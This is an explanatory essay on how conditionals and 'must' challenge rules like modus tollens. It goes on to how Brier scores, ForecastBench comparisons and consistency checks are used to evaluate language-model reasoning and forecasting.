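Lean can check a proof because its designers defined exactly what its arrow means. A proof of "Rain → the moon is made of cheese" is a function that turns any proof of rain into a proof that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who can prove in Lean that it didn't rain can also prove this statement, since there is no proof of rain for the function to convert. The English word "if" doesn't obviously work like that, and philosophers disagree about how it does work, so they have no agreed way to judge whether some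 everyday arguments are valid.

Suppose a friend draws a card from an ordinary pack and puts it face down on the table. You haven't looked at it, and you reason as follows:

1. If the card isn't red, it must be black.
2. It is not the case that the card must be black.
3. So the card is red.

Both premises seem right, because for all you know the card might be red. But the conclusion has only an even chance of being true. The argument looks like modus tollens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Some philosophers conclude that modus tollens fails for sentences with "must". Others keep the rule and say that "must" in the first premise covers the whole conditional, so the second premise doesn't deny the conditional's second half.

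Even modus ponens has a disputed case, which the philosopher Vann McGee described in 1985 using the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. The first premise is that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. The second is that a Republican will win. By modus ponens, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Lean would accept a direct translation of this argument, but many people reject the conclusion because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won.

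Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 language models on these kinds of arguments in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). All made some basic mistakes, though fewer when they wrote a chain of thought first. Even the best models gave inconsistent answers to related arguments, and their answers about complex conditionals differed from reported human judgements.

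Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the two standards are still useful. It's unclear whether a difference from human judgement is a mistake, because people misjudge validity when they like a conclusion, as the content effects show, yet their judgements are also the main evidence of what "if" and "must" mean. A contradiction, however, is a fault on any theory. For example, "It is not the case that the card must be black" and "The card might not be black" plainly mean the same thing, so a model that refuses to conclude "The card is red" from the first wording but accepts it from the second has made a mistake, whoever is right about modus tollens. Højer's invariance measures test for this kind of stability in a model's probabilities.

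### Two sailors

Most forecasts don't follow from their premises under any theory of logic, so we have to judge them by what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a storm follows 70% of red mornings. On such a morning, a cautious sailor puts the probability of a storm at 0.70, and a bold one puts it at 0.95.

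| Forecast | Score if a storm comes | Score if none comes | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The bold sailor does better on seven mornings out of ten, but worse on average, because his rare mistakes cost him so much. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last part, here 0.21, comes from the weather, and no forecaster who knows only the colour of the sky can avoid it. The first part is the penalty for too much or too little confidence. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating.

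A few outcomes aren't enough to judge which sailor forecasts better. Over ten red mornings, the bold sailor has the better total if at least nine bring storms, which has about a 15% chance of happening. Over hundreds of mornings, he will almost certainly have the worse total.

Good forecasting also requires informative evidence, as well as confidence that matches it. In a town with storms on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning scores 0.25. Her neighbour reads the barometer and says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. If those figures are right, he scores 0.09. Neither claims more than the evidence allows, but he has found better evidence. The score doesn't depend on the reasons forecasters give, so a good record shows that something a forecaster relies on carries information about the weather, though it may not be what the forecaster cites.

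The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasts by people and models. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the outcomes in its training data. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in that comparison. Both figures are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, a gap of 0.02 would mean that the model's probabilities typically differed from theirs by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02.

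Using a straight-line projection, the institute estimated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have closed, but the projection doesn't confirm that it has.

### Contradictions that cannot wait

We can't score a forecast about 2030 until then, but we can catch some bad forecasts today by asking about related events and checking whether the answers are consistent. For example, the probability that a storm comes and the harbour closes must not exceed the probability that a storm comes, because the storm comes in every case where both happen. In general, P(A and B) must not exceed P(A).

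Suppose a model gives a storm a probability of 0.30, and in another conversation gives a storm that closes the harbour 0.40. Giving both 0.35 would be better, even though we don't know which of the original numbers is wrong. The table shows the sum of the two Brier scores for each possible outcome.

| What happens | Total for 0.30 and 0.40 | Total for 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| A storm comes and the harbour closes | 0.850 | 0.845 |
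| A storm comes and the harbour stays open | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No storm comes | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The consistent pair scores better whatever the weather does. A gambler could also profit from anyone willing to bet at the model's probabilities. He buys a ticket from them for 30p that pays £1 if a storm comes, and sells them a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if a storm closes the harbour. He gains at least 10p, because whenever he has to pay £1 on the ticket he sold, he also collects £1 on the one he bought.

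In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measure a model's consistency by how much a gambler could earn from contradictions in its forecasts. Their program generates sets of related questions, collects the model's forecasts and calculates the profit. Models that were more consistent by this measure also tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so consistency is some guide to accuracy.

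The consistency check is only a guide, because a forecaster can be consistent and still be badly wrong. Someone who invents a detailed history of the next ten years, and gives every event in it a probability of 1 and everything else 0, will never contradict herself. The way we ask also affects what the check measures. If we ask both questions about the storm in one conversation, the model can adjust its second answer to fit the first, which shows that it recognises how the two events are related. Asking in separate conversations shows whether its estimates respect that relation when the text doesn't point it out.
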